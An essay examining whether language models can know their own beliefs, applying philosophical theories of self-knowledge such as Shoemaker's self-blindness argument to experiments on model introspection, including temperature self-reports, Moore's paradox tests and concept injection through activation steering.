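*Theory of mind* is the knowledge people use to work out what others think and want. Some psychologists, including Alison Gopnik, hold that people use the same knowledge to find out about their own minds. Nichols and Stich agree that people use it to reason about their own minds, for example to explain why they did something, but hold that a separate mechanism detects what they currently believe or want. If so, injury or illness could damage people's ability to detect their own beliefs and desires but spare their ability to reason about minds, or the reverse. Researchers call such a pair of opposite losses a *double dissociation* and usually take it as a sign of separate mechanisms.

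Nichols and Stich suggest that autism impairs theory of mind but leaves the monitoring mechanism intact. In a 1985 study, autistic children with an average age of about 12 failed a test of understanding that someone else has a false belief, while children with Down's syndrome did quite well. Yet autistic adults can describe their own thoughts. Russell Hurlburt and colleagues gave beepers to three adults with Asperger's syndrome, a diagnosis then given to autistic people with near-normal IQs, and asked them to write down what was in their minds whenever the beeper sounded. One said that he had been trying to figure out why a new key didn't work, and had pictured it turning in the lock.

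They see the opposite pattern in some people with schizophrenia, who feel that an outside force controls their actions or removes their thoughts. Hurlburt tried the beeper method with four people with schizophrenia, and two could not do the task while they had symptoms. In a separate study, Christopher Frith and Rhiannon Corcoran found that patients with these feelings of outside control answered questions about other people's minds quite well.

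This evidence is weak. The two schizophrenia studies tested different patients, so they don't show that any one person had lost the ability to detect their own thoughts but kept the ability to understand other people's. Someone might also fail to describe their thoughts during a psychotic episode for many reasons other than a broken monitor. All three autistic adults in the beeper study could pass simple theory-of-mind tests, so they may have used theory of mind on themselves.

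The philosopher Peter Carruthers interpreted the beeper study the opposite way. Two of the three adults reported only visual images, and the third reported nothing when the beeper sounded. Carruthers took this to suggest that autistic people may have severe difficulty accessing their own thoughts. Nichols and Stich reply that people who rarely think about minds will have less to say about them, just as someone who knows nothing about birds may not mention a rare one in a forest. They add that even the third man could discuss his current experience in an interview.

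Carruthers makes a more general objection in the National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011). Many experiments show that people confabulate about their own current or very recent thoughts and make the same mistakes about themselves as about others. He argues that they must be interpreting themselves, at least in these cases. Defenders of inner sense therefore have to say that people have two methods of self-knowledge.

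Nichols and Stich had already accepted two methods, monitoring and theory of mind, and they point out that many famous mistakes concern causes. In one experiment, people tolerated stronger electric shocks after taking a placebo that they expected to cause palpitations, but most denied that the placebo had affected them. They were wrong about why they had acted, not about what they believed. This reply doesn't help with the cases Carruthers has in mind, where people report thoughts they never had. Nichols and Stich also leave open which method prevails when the two disagree. Unless they settle this, they can attribute every correct self-ascription to the monitor and every mistake to theory of mind.

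Even a convincing double dissociation would be stronger evidence against Carruthers than against Shoemaker. The constitutive view is compatible with someone knowing their own beliefs but struggling to identify other people's, provided they have the concept of belief. The schizophrenia cases are more relevant, because a state seems to be present without the usual self-ascription. But these patients' rationality may be impaired, and their difficulties mainly concern intentions and passing thoughts.

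### The demand for a second-order process

Research on language models faces a similar problem, because a correct report about an internal state might not come from detecting that state. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two requirements for introspection in the inner-sense tradition. One is *privileged access*, which means that the correct answer must depend on the model's internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the text alone. If t is the text, h(t) the activations it produces and y(t) the correct answer, they require

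a large I(h(t); y(t)) together with a small I(t; y(t)),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The activations follow from the text and the parameters, so someone who had both could run the network and find the answer. The requirement concerns observers who have only the text.

An experiment on belief shows how a test can fail this requirement. Another team had given models false information, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and measured how strongly the activations favoured each answer. They sorted the measurements into three groups and asked the models to predict the group for new cases. Singh and colleagues trained a simple probe on the same task, using only the model's initial vectors for pairs such as "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them. In one comparison the probe was right 57% of the time, against 48% for the model, and it also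 did better in the other three. This shows that a correct prediction didn't require access to the models' internal states. It doesn't establish that the models used the same clues as the probe, which had learned from 450 examples while the models had only 30.

Singh and colleagues don't count privileged access alone as introspection, because everything a language model does depends on its activations. A model that classifies a film review as positive uses its internal representation of the review to do so, and nobody calls that introspection. They therefore also require a *second-order process*, a computation whose input is a representation of another computation in the same system. Such a process should have circuits separable from those that do the first-order work, and it should have its own kinds of failure.

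This approach draws on research on human confidence. Two people can answer the same number of questions correctly while one is much better at telling which of their answers are right. Interfering with parts of the prefrontal cortex can make people's confidence less accurate without making their answers worse. In the cake model, a first-order failure would be setting the oven to a different temperature from the one it had learned. A second-order failure would be consistently using 450°F while denying that it believed this was the right temperature. Singh and colleagues conclude that answers alone can't establish introspection and that researchers also need evidence about the mechanism, such as an intervention that disrupts the model's reports but not its behaviour.

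This is a fair test of inner sense but not of self-knowledge in general. On the constitutive view there is no separate process to find, so a model could fail the test and still know what it believes. The test could also be too strict for some versions of inner sense. Nichols and Stich say the contents of a box need not share a location in the brain, and a detector spread through a network might be impossible to remove without damaging other abilities.

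### Proprioception in language models

People know where their arms are without looking. This sense, called *proprioception*, depends on receptors in the muscles, and an observer can check whether the person is right. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) proposes that some of what researchers call introspection in language models is closer to proprioception. A model's report of its own state counts as proprioceptive if it meets three criteria. The state must exist independently of the report, so that someone with full access to the network can check it. The state must not be directly observable in the text. Finally, natural changes in the state must change the report, even when the text stays the same.

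Geiping's main example comes from models in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The model has to answer questions such as which expert the router in layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". In one tested model, each layer has 256 experts, so guessing would almost never work. Geiping trained models on such questions, taking the correct answer from the network's current state each time because training alters the routing. Questions that a model could answer by memorising the usual expert for a word counted for less.

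The main model learned most of the tasks, including reporting its second or third choice for the next word, but it did not learn to report the top expert's share of the routing weight. It could answer questions about the routing behind its own earlier answers about routing, although its training had not included such questions.

The evidence that these reports depend on the state itself is mixed. Tiny rounding differences sometimes change which of two nearly tied experts the router picks, even though the text is identical. The model usually named one of the two but could only guess which one the router had picked, so it failed the third criterion in the cases that test it most directly. When Geiping altered the routing, models that had completed the training still did better than chance, except when a completely random expert replaced the top one. This suggests some causal connection between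 the routing and the reports, but altering the routing also disturbs the rest of the computation.

For routing, the proposal nearly fits the broad perceptual model. The router's choice exists whether or not the model reports it, and training can produce at least partly reliable reports of it. However, Geiping does not call for a dedicated circuit, so these reports could lack the second-order process that Singh and colleagues require. Singh and colleagues also warn that training may install a new mechanism for one task, so success might not show that ordinary models have an inner sense.

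This leaves the dispute about belief open. Geiping excludes introspection from the senses partly on the ground that monitoring a human mental state helps to constitute it. An inner-sense theorist would reject that claim, which is close to Shoemaker's position. If beliefs are as independent of self-ascription as routing is of reports about it, a model could in principle have a sense of its beliefs too. That sense would be harder to train, because the experimenter can read the router's choice from a single run, whereas a belief shows in how a network answers, infers and chooses across many situations. One reading of the network's activations therefore can't supply the correct answer for training.

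## The hypothesis that language models are self-blind

The cake model could describe its own beliefs correctly without having any sense of them. It might infer them from the 450°F it wrote in three recipes earlier in the conversation. It might also draw on what its training text shows AI assistants tend to say about themselves, and answer as the well-informed assistant it has learned to play would. An outsider could use the same evidence, so the model is self-blind if it has no other basis for its descriptions.

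In Shoemaker's 1988 definition, which Parrott quotes, a self-blind creature can find out what it believes only "in a third-person way". For a language model, self-blindness comes to three claims:

- The model has first-order beliefs, which show in its consistent answers, inferences and choices.
- It is rational and has the concept of belief. For example, it can work out that a baker is wrong about her oven and predict what she will do.
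- It can learn what it believes only from its training text, the character it has learned to play, and its own visible output.

```
belief that p ---> inferences, choices, answers about p
                              |
                              v
                       visible output -----+

|
training text about minds and AI ----------+---> self-ascription ---> self-report

|
learned character -------------------------+
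```

The belief still affects the self-report, because it affects what the model writes, and the model can read what it has written. But the belief does not directly cause the self-ascription, as it does on the inner-sense view.

A self-blind model could also guess its own beliefs. If it takes 450°F to be correct and assumes that well-informed systems like itself believe what is correct, it will conclude that it believes 450°F is correct. It would conclude the same about any other assistant it considered well informed. Someone who uses transparency doesn't need an assumption about what well-informed systems believe, and can report a belief they know most experts reject.

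Two other hypotheses would explain unreliable self-reports without contradicting Shoemaker's view. The first is that the model has no beliefs. If the cake model wrote oven code for 350°F but changed its answer whenever someone reworded the question, it would have no belief to overlook. The second is that the model has beliefs but lacks the concept of belief, in which case it doesn't meet the rationality proviso. To be the creature Shoemaker considered impossible, a model would have to meet the proviso and still be blind to all its beliefs.

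The learned character is the least familiar of the three sources. Murray Shanahan describes chatbots as playing the role of a helpful assistant. In *Missing the Subject*, the philosopher Daria Zakharova compares the assistant's self-reports to a fictional character's diary. The diary may read as introspective, and the real author may have introspected a little to make it lifelike, but readers can't tell from it what was going on in the author's mind. In the same way, "I believe that cakes bake at 350°F" might be true of the assistant character but false of the network that plays it.

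### Human precedents

Some psychologists think people often know themselves in much the way an outsider would. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 152 students to read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, yet 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted that it would have had this effect on them.

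Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying the same everyday theory about what moves readers. They adopted the psychologist Daryl Bem's principle that if people's reports about themselves match observers' predictions, there is no need to suppose that the reports draw on "a fount of privileged knowledge".

However, like the people who took the placebo, the students were mistaken only about causes. Another experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe separates knowing what one thinks from knowing how one came to think it. Bem and a colleague had students write essays against their own opinions. Those who thought they had freely chosen to write the essay moved towards the position they had defended. They reported their new opinion, but said they had already held it a week earlier. A cake model like these students would know that it believes 450°F is correct, but would wrongly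 say that it always had.

Other studies in the review come closer to self-blindness. In one, people with a fear of snakes looked at slides while listening to a fake heartbeat that they thought was their own, which stayed steady whenever a snake appeared. They later went closer to a live boa constrictor than a comparison group did, but they didn't report being less afraid when asked. Most of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed found effects on behaviour or physiology but no significant difference in what people said. This suggests that a changed attitude can guide behaviour without showing up in self-reports. But the attitudes were mostly feelings and motives, and Shoemaker could reply that they were not available in his sense. Nisbett and Wilson also conceded that their evidence did not prove people could never report their mental processes accurately.

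Carruthers's theory covers beliefs as well. He holds that people use a single faculty to understand all minds, including their own, and that it has no direct access to beliefs or decisions. It has to interpret evidence such as behaviour, circumstances, mental images and inner speech. This is the theory of human self-knowledge closest to the hypothesis about language models. But nobody else can hear a person's inner speech, so people have evidence about themselves that outsiders lack and aren't fully self-blind.

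Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, often where the user can't see it. Comșa and Shanahan compare this text to the inner monologue that people describe. But a researcher can copy the text and give it to another model, which nobody can do with inner speech. If a second model can work out the first model's beliefs from the same text, the first model doesn't need special access to report them correctly.

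### The privileged-access test

Comșa and Shanahan's definition of introspection would not distinguish a self-blind model from one with an inner sense. The causal link it requires between state and report may run through text that anyone can read. Their main example concerns *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. The software divides every logit z by the temperature T before it computes the probabilities, so the probability of a token is proportional to

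e^(z/T).

If the logit for "Rome" exceeds the logit for "Paris" by 2, "Rome" is about 55 times as likely as "Paris" at a temperature of 0.5, but only about 3.8 times as likely at 1.5.

Comșa and Shanahan prompted Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, described this as simple and factual, and answered that its temperature was low. At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered that its temperature was high. They counted both reports as minimal introspection because the temperature had affected the sentence, which in turn had affected the judgement. They did not claim that Gemini's reports were reliably correct. They point out that their definition of introspection fits theories on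 which people understand themselves the same way they understand others.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with an analogy. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them and shows them the thermometer. The person correctly says that they have a fever, and their temperature caused the reading, but they haven't introspected. Song and colleagues propose a stricter test, under which a process counts as introspection only if it reveals a system's internal states more reliably than any process that a third party with no special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less. The process needn't be infallible. One later study that builds on this idea, *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), compares privileged access to knowing that one is hungry without watching one's own behaviour.

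Song and colleagues repeated the temperature task with four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. They asked for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or a sentence of no specified kind about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Song and colleagues also compared models that judged their own temperature with models that judged another model's from the prompt and the sentence. Neither did better than chance.

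Zakharova instead describes the underlying weakness as possible error about whose state it is. Someone who feels hungry can't sensibly ask, "Somebody is hungry, but is it me?" The corresponding question does make sense for a model that infers a temperature from a paragraph, because another model might have written the paragraph. Similarly, a self-blind cake model could mistake another system's recipes for its own if someone inserted them into its side of the conversation.

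The temperature results provide little evidence about belief. The software applies the temperature after the network has computed its logits, so the network could learn the setting only from the text. None of the theories of self-knowledge predicts that the network would have direct access to the setting.

When the privileged-access test is applied to belief, the result depends on what the third party is allowed to do. If the third party can question the cake model, they can simply ask, "Is 450°F the normal temperature for baking a cake?" The answer reveals the model's belief about as easily and reliably as the model's own report would, so the model fails the test. People who use transparency would fail for the same reason, even though they are not self-blind, because anyone could find out what they think about a third world war by asking them whether there will be one.

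A better comparison for belief is with a *matched observer*, a second system that has the same public evidence as the model and comparable computing power, but can't access the model's internal states or ask it new questions. If the model reports its own beliefs more accurately than the observer does, that counts against self-blindness. But it doesn't show whether the model used transparency or an inner sense, or whether the belief already included the self-ascription.

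### Grammar and word prediction

The observer must also closely resemble the model. Otherwise, the model might predict itself better than the observer does only because the two learned different things in training. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, addressed this by comparing models that ranged from nearly identical to unrelated. They tested 21 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral families, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

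The first experiment used 1,048 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". Song and colleagues measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the log probabilities that the model gave the two sentences,

Δ = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

For the second measure, they asked the model questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" in eight wordings and calculated how strongly it favoured one answer. If a model's answers draw on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match a near twin's. Some of the twins had the same training from a different random start.

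Every model chose the grammatical sentence more often than chance by both measures. But the two measures agreed only weakly, scoring about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the main analysis, Song and colleagues kept the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. The average correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A model's answers did not match its own probabilities significantly better than they matched those of a near twin. They matched the probabilities of unrelated models less well, but the lower similarity between those models explained this. The results were much the same for the largest models alone.

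The second experiment tested word prediction instead of grammar. Models had to choose between two continuations for passages from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and strings of random words, with 1,000 items of each kind. Song and colleagues included the nonsense and random words, which have no correct answer, so that models would be less likely to agree simply because they had learned the same facts. Again they found no special match between a model's answers and its own probabilities.

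This is a careful test, but if two models assign almost the same probabilities, neither has much private information to report. The questions are also about English rather than the model. A model can judge which sentence is better without considering which one it would be more likely to write, just as people recognise mistakes that they often make themselves. So the experiments show that explicit judgements about language differ from the tendencies that produce it, but not that models have beliefs they can't ascribe to themselves.

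They also concern older models, all released in 2024. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) treats the finding as limited to some smaller models, and Song and colleagues accept that larger, closed models might do better. Other researchers have reported that models trained to predict their own behaviour can do so better than other models trained on the same record of it, but Song and colleagues question whether the models were similar enough for a fair comparison.

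### Moore's paradox as a recalled rule

Shoemaker's argument that self-blindness is impossible begins with George's ability to see what is wrong with "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues published the first test of whether language models see it too. They used 12 models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon, Gemma 4 and Claude Haiku families and 200 everyday claims, such as "The side gate is closed." Each claim appeared in three sentences:

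- **Moorean:** "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that."
- **Coherent:** "The side gate is closed, but that's okay."
- **Contradictory:** "The side gate is closed, but it isn't."

The researchers told the models that someone called Robin had sincerely said one of these and asked whether it made sense. Overall, models accepted the coherent sentences most often, the Moorean sentences less often and the contradictions least often. People rank them in the same order. Rewording the Moorean sentences, or inserting other material between their two halves, generally did not make them more acceptable to the models.

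The models' answers also depended on what Robin was doing. In one version, a teacher had asked her to read the first half of her sentence aloud from a worksheet and add a comment. Acceptance of the Moorean sentence rose by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and 40 points when they didn't. Acceptance of the coherent sentence rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. Acceptance of "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which she hadn't read from the worksheet, fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without it. The answers therefore depended on more than the classroom setting or the form of the sentence.

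Next, Zheng and colleagues tested whether these judgements came from reasoning about the speaker. They described 12 situations that differed in what was true, what evidence Robin had, what she believed and what she was doing. In one task, the model rated how likely she was to say each of four sentences in a given situation. In the other, it heard a sentence and rated how likely she was to be in each situation. A listener who reasons about speakers should follow

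P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation).

If the model assigns zero probability to Robin saying a sentence in some situation, the last term is zero, so the model should never conclude from the sentence that she is in that situation.

With reasoning, the models allowed between 27 and 58% of the situations they should have excluded for the Moorean sentence, depending on the model family. Without reasoning, they allowed between 2 and 34%. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe, but her fear makes her believe that it isn't. Most of the Qwen models, all the Gemma models and Haiku expected her to say that it was unsafe, and ruled out "It is safe, but I don't believe that." But when they were given that sentence, they treated the frightened Robin as someone who might well have said it.

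The models' written reasoning suggests another source for their judgements. Zheng and colleagues had a separate model sort the steps in 1,741 pieces of reasoning. When the Moorean sentence appeared without further context, 70% of the pieces applied a rule to reach the answer "No". Some models named Moore's paradox, and others stated that a sincere assertion implies belief. No model worked out what Robin could assert from her evidence and beliefs. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models know the paradox as a fact about certain sentences and do not derive it from what assertion requires of a speaker. They warn that written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produces an answer, so the mismatch between the two rating tasks is stronger evidence.

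Shoemaker's argument requires George to see what is wrong with Moorean sentences because he understands belief, and to work out what he should say from what he takes to be true. A model could behave like George without this reasoning, just by remembering that philosophers call such sentences absurd. Its behaviour would then be the kind of imitation that Byrne and Paul had in mind when they asked whether Shoemaker had only described a way to fake self-knowledge.

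But part of what Zheng and colleagues call a rule is reasoning that George might use. About 48% of all pieces of reasoning included the principle that sincere assertion implies belief, which is also the standard explanation of the paradox. George could apply this principle to Robin in a single step, without considering every situation she might be in. Knowing the name of the paradox doesn't show a lack of understanding either, since philosophy students know it too.

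The experiment also concerns Robin's beliefs rather than the models' own. This makes it useful for testing whether a model has the concept of belief, because that test shouldn't depend on self-ascriptions. The models recognise that asserting something differs from reading it aloud, but they apply the connection between assertion and belief inconsistently. The experiment doesn't test self-blindness, because no model had to coordinate what it said about the rain with what it said about its own belief, as George must.

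Someone could ask the cake model whether cakes bake at 450°F and then whether it believes that they do. If both questions came in one conversation, the model could read its first answer and repeat it, as an outsider could. In separate conversations, it would have no earlier answer to read, so matching answers would suggest that it had used its belief about cakes to answer the second question. But they wouldn't show whether the model was ascribing a belief to itself when it said "I believe that", or had merely learned that the two questions call for the same answer.

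## What activation steering shows about access to internal states

Steering can change what a model treats as true without changing the text of the conversation. Suppose a researcher takes Llama as it was before Slocum and colleagues trained it on false documents about cakes, and finds a vector that makes it rely on 450°F instead of 350°F as the baking temperature. While the researcher adds this vector, the model writes oven code for 450°F, uses that temperature in recipes and defends it against objections, so it meets the standard for believing that cakes bake at 450°F. The researcher then opens a new conversation, keeps adding the vector and asks the model whether it believes this.

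Much of the research so far has used a simpler intervention, injecting the vector for a concept such as oceans. The model becomes more inclined to talk about oceans, but it doesn't form an opinion about them. The three accounts make different predictions for a model that is only more inclined to talk about something than for one that has an opinion about it.

| | A vector changes a belief | A vector injects a mere concept |
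|---|---|---|
| Constitutive view | The self-ascription changes whenever the belief does, provided the model stays rational and keeps the concept of belief | No prediction |
| Inner sense | The self-ascription usually changes too, but the detector can miss the new belief | The model may notice, if it monitors passing thoughts as well as beliefs |
| Self-blindness | The self-ascription changes only once visible text reveals the new belief | The model notices only once the concept appears in its text |

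Suppose the researcher gradually raises the strength of the cake vector and measures, in separate conversations, how often the model relies on 450°F (b) and how often it ascribes that belief to itself (s). On the constitutive view, s should rise with b, regardless of the layer at which the researcher adds the vector. If b climbed from 5% to 90% while s stayed at 5%, the model would have an available belief that it didn't ascribe to itself. Shoemaker could answer that the steering had damaged the model's rationality or its concept of belief, so the researcher would have to test both under the same vector.

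On the inner-sense view, the layer where the vector is added could matter a great deal, because information in a language model flows from lower layers to higher ones. If the detector is in layer 30, a vector added at layer 20 would reach it, but a vector added at layer 40 would not change its input until the model writes something that the vector has influenced. The layers above 40 could still produce oven code for 450°F, so the model would act on one belief and report another.

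A self-blind model can rely only on public evidence. If it hasn't yet written anything about baking, the steering has produced no such evidence, so s should not change. But s could still rise if the model guessed by assuming that well-informed assistants believe what is correct. The researcher can check for this by asking the model what other assistants believe.

If s rose along with b, the result would be less decisive than if s failed to rise, because both transparency and an inner sense that happened to work would produce the rise.

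The constitutive view doesn't predict whether a model will notice an injected concept, such as oceans, because a concept isn't a belief. Someone can have a tune in their head without believing anything about it. Nichols and Stich, by contrast, think that people monitor their current thoughts as well as their beliefs, so they could expect a similar thinker to notice an injected concept at least some of the time. Self-blindness is strictly a claim about beliefs, but if a model learns about itself only from text, it should learn about its passing thoughts only from text too.

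### Asking a model whether it notices an injected concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried concept injection on nine Claude models from Anthropic. To obtain a vector for a word, Lindsey gave the model a prompt such as "Tell me about dust", recorded its activations just before the answer, and subtracted the average activations for other words. In the experiment, Lindsey told the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Lindsey added the vector to the model's activations from just before this question until the end of the answer.

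Another Claude model graded the answers. To succeed, the model had to answer coherently, claim to detect something, name the right concept, and make the claim before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model that had already written about dust could infer from its own words that the concept had been injected, as a self-blind model would.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. The publicly released models never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Weak injections often went unnoticed, and strong ones dominated the answer, so that a model injected with "dust" mentioned a speck of dust as if it could see one. One model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In another failed trial, with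 the vector for "amphitheaters" added at a later layer, the model first denied noticing anything. It then wrote that its mental state felt like its "typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer. A self-blind model would detect an injection in this way, from evidence in its own text.

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective awareness only if it meets four conditions. The description must be accurate. It must be *grounded*, meaning that it would have been different if the state had been different. It must be *internal*, meaning that the state's influence on it doesn't pass through words the model has already written. Finally, it must come from a *metacognitive representation*, in which the model represents the state as its own. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a network so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking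 about. It begins "I am thinking about", and the next word is "love". This answer is accurate, grounded and internal, but it fails the fourth condition because the network produced it without representing the state as its own.

This is why Lindsey asks the model whether there is an injected thought before asking what it is. A tendency to say "dust" doesn't directly produce a "yes", so Lindsey argues that the model must first have registered something about its own state. Lindsey concedes that this evidence is indirect and that none of the experiments directly shows a metacognitive representation.

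The injections might simply have made the model more likely to say yes. To check, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and found no increase in yes answers. Random vectors had less effect than concept vectors, producing reports of an injected thought in only 9 of 100 trials even at a much greater strength. Subtracting a concept vector worked about as well as adding one, although a subtracted concept has no obvious meaning. In these trials the models named words such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", with no pattern that Lindsey could find.

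The ability also depended on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested any awareness of the concept.

### Taking responsibility for a word

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to belief because it concerns what a model meant to do. Lindsey put an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into the model's side of the conversation and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally described the word as an accident. When Lindsey also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before the word appeared, the model tended to accept the word as intentional.

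The text is the same in both versions, so an outsider who read the conversation would have to give the same answer about each. The model's answers differed, which self-blindness about intentions doesn't predict. But the model may have inferred an intention rather than remembered one. Because "bread" was already active while the model processed the earlier text, the word may have seemed less out of place, and people generally intend to say words that fit the conversation. If so, the internal state changed how the model read the conversation, and the model then judged its own intention as it would have judged someone else's.

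This effect was strongest at an earlier layer than the one that worked best for detecting injected thoughts. Lindsey takes this to suggest that the two rely on different mechanisms, so a model might have access to one kind of state but not another.

### How an intervention can bypass the state it changes

Morris and Plunkett, in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that when an experimenter changes a model's internal state and the model's report also changes, the intervention might have caused both changes without the state causing the report. They call this *causal bypassing*.

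```
grounded:    intervention ---> internal state ---> report

bypassed:    intervention ---> internal state
                  |
                  +----------------------------> report
```

In both cases the report is accurate and changes when the experimenter intervenes. Bypassing can easily explain how a model names an injected concept, because the "dust" vector makes the model more likely to write "dust" in almost any context, including after "the injected thought is about". Morris and Plunkett thought that detecting an injection was less likely to involve bypassing, because a vector for dust has nothing to do with the idea of having received an injection. They could see no way for the vector to make the model answer "yes" except through the state it had changed.

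A reader named Derek replied with a story about a playwright who is bet $1,000 that she can't work the word "aardvark" into her play naturally. She is writing a scene in which a neuroscientist stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether he feels anything, so she has the patient say yes, he sees an aardvark. The patient says yes before he mentions the aardvark, but she wrote the yes only to set up the aardvark. A model steered toward dust might likewise claim to detect a thought because the claim sets up a mention of dust.

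Lindsey then changed the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could now bring up dust after answering no. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials, much as before. This makes the playwright explanation less likely, though a model could still be biased toward the more dramatic answer. One reader suggested a tougher version, in which the prompt says the researcher sometimes injects thoughts about trains, but the actual injection is about dust. If the injection merely pushes the model toward talking about dust, answering no would then give it a better opening to do so.

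Bypassing is a greater risk when the experimenter steers a belief. A vector that makes a model answer yes to "Do cakes bake at 450°F?" may push it towards yes on any question that mentions cakes and 450°F, including "Do you believe that cakes bake at 450°F?" The experimenter would need control questions that contain the same words but should still be answered no, such as "Does a cookbook author who has always used 350°F believe that cakes bake at 450°F?"

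The grounded diagram also fits inner sense better than Shoemaker's constitutive view, on which a belief causes the words of a self-report but not the self-ascription. An experiment that required the belief to cause a separate self-ascription would therefore assume that his view is false rather than test it.

### Detection without identification

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated Lindsey's experiment on two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They injected Lindsey's 50 concepts and 771 others at several strengths and layers, making almost 88,000 injections in total. They also scored detection and identification separately, whereas Lindsey had counted only answers that did both.

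Excluding unintelligible answers, Qwen reported an injection in 4 to 54% of trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in only 1 to 14%. For Llama, the ranges were 4 to 32% and 1 to 13%. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

If a model could partly make out the injected concept, its wrong guesses should often be close to it, such as "sea" for "ocean". But of the 4,733 times Qwen named a specific wrong concept, 74.8% were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%. Even when Lederman and Mahowald excluded "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts they had injected. Qwen also gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked simply to "Name a word", so "apple" may be its default answer.

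They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. On this hypothesis, a correct guess comes from the steering itself, which makes the model more likely to say the injected word. Three further experiments fit the hypothesis:

- They replaced the model's "Ok", with which it acknowledges the instructions, with the injected word, for example "Bread". This raised Qwen's rate of correct identification by up to 18 percentage points and its rate of detection by at most 11. The stray word alone caused no false alarms.
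- When they stopped steering before the model began its answer, correct identifications became much rarer.
- Correct guesses tended to come later in an answer than wrong ones, as if the steering needed time to prevail.

The trials with the stray word also bear on self-blindness. A model that relied on its own visible output should have treated "Bread" as a clue and sometimes reported an injection that hadn't happened, but neither model did.

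Other controls are less favourable to the models. Lederman and Mahowald asked the steered models whether *another* model had received an injection. At many layers, the models answered yes as often as they did about themselves, which suggests that the injection merely makes them answer yes to this sort of question. At one combination of layer and strength where Qwen did report more injections in itself than in others, it also answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate at which it reported injections in itself, so some of the effect remains at such layers. But subtracting either of them from that rate doesn't give the true rate of detection, because an absurd question may prompt fewer yes answers than a plausible one.

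Another report, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, found no effect in the same model. The two findings may be compatible, since the report's author applied a strict criterion to the model's answers, while Lederman and Mahowald count "yes, an apple" as a detection. The null result led the author to suspect that Anthropic's training gives Claude's assistant character an ability that Llama's lacks. Lindsey's results give this some support, because Claude models that had not been trained to act as assistants raised many false alarms and did no better than chance overall. However, a model that reports no injection may still contain signs of one. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found clear signs inside a Qwen model whose answers denied an injection.

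### Odd prompts and odd activations

In each of Lindsey's trials, either the experimenter had injected a concept or everything was normal, so "Something injected a thought into me" and "my current state is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims by adding a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and wanted to relate everything to it.

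When they could answer only "injection" or "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B repeated the pattern Lindsey had reported, detecting many injections and raising very few false alarms. But both models also classified many of the obsessive prompts as injections, which is a reason to doubt Llama's results. Taken at face value, those results would make Llama considerably more introspective than Lindsey's Claude models. When Singh and colleagues added a third answer, for a manipulation of the text, Llama performed close to chance and chose "injection" too often, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

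A crude mechanism could produce the original results. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the total size of some activation exceeds a threshold. Its reports would depend on the internal state and would often be right, but the rule wouldn't represent a thought or a self having one. The original experiment can't distinguish such a rule from the second-order process they require for introspection.

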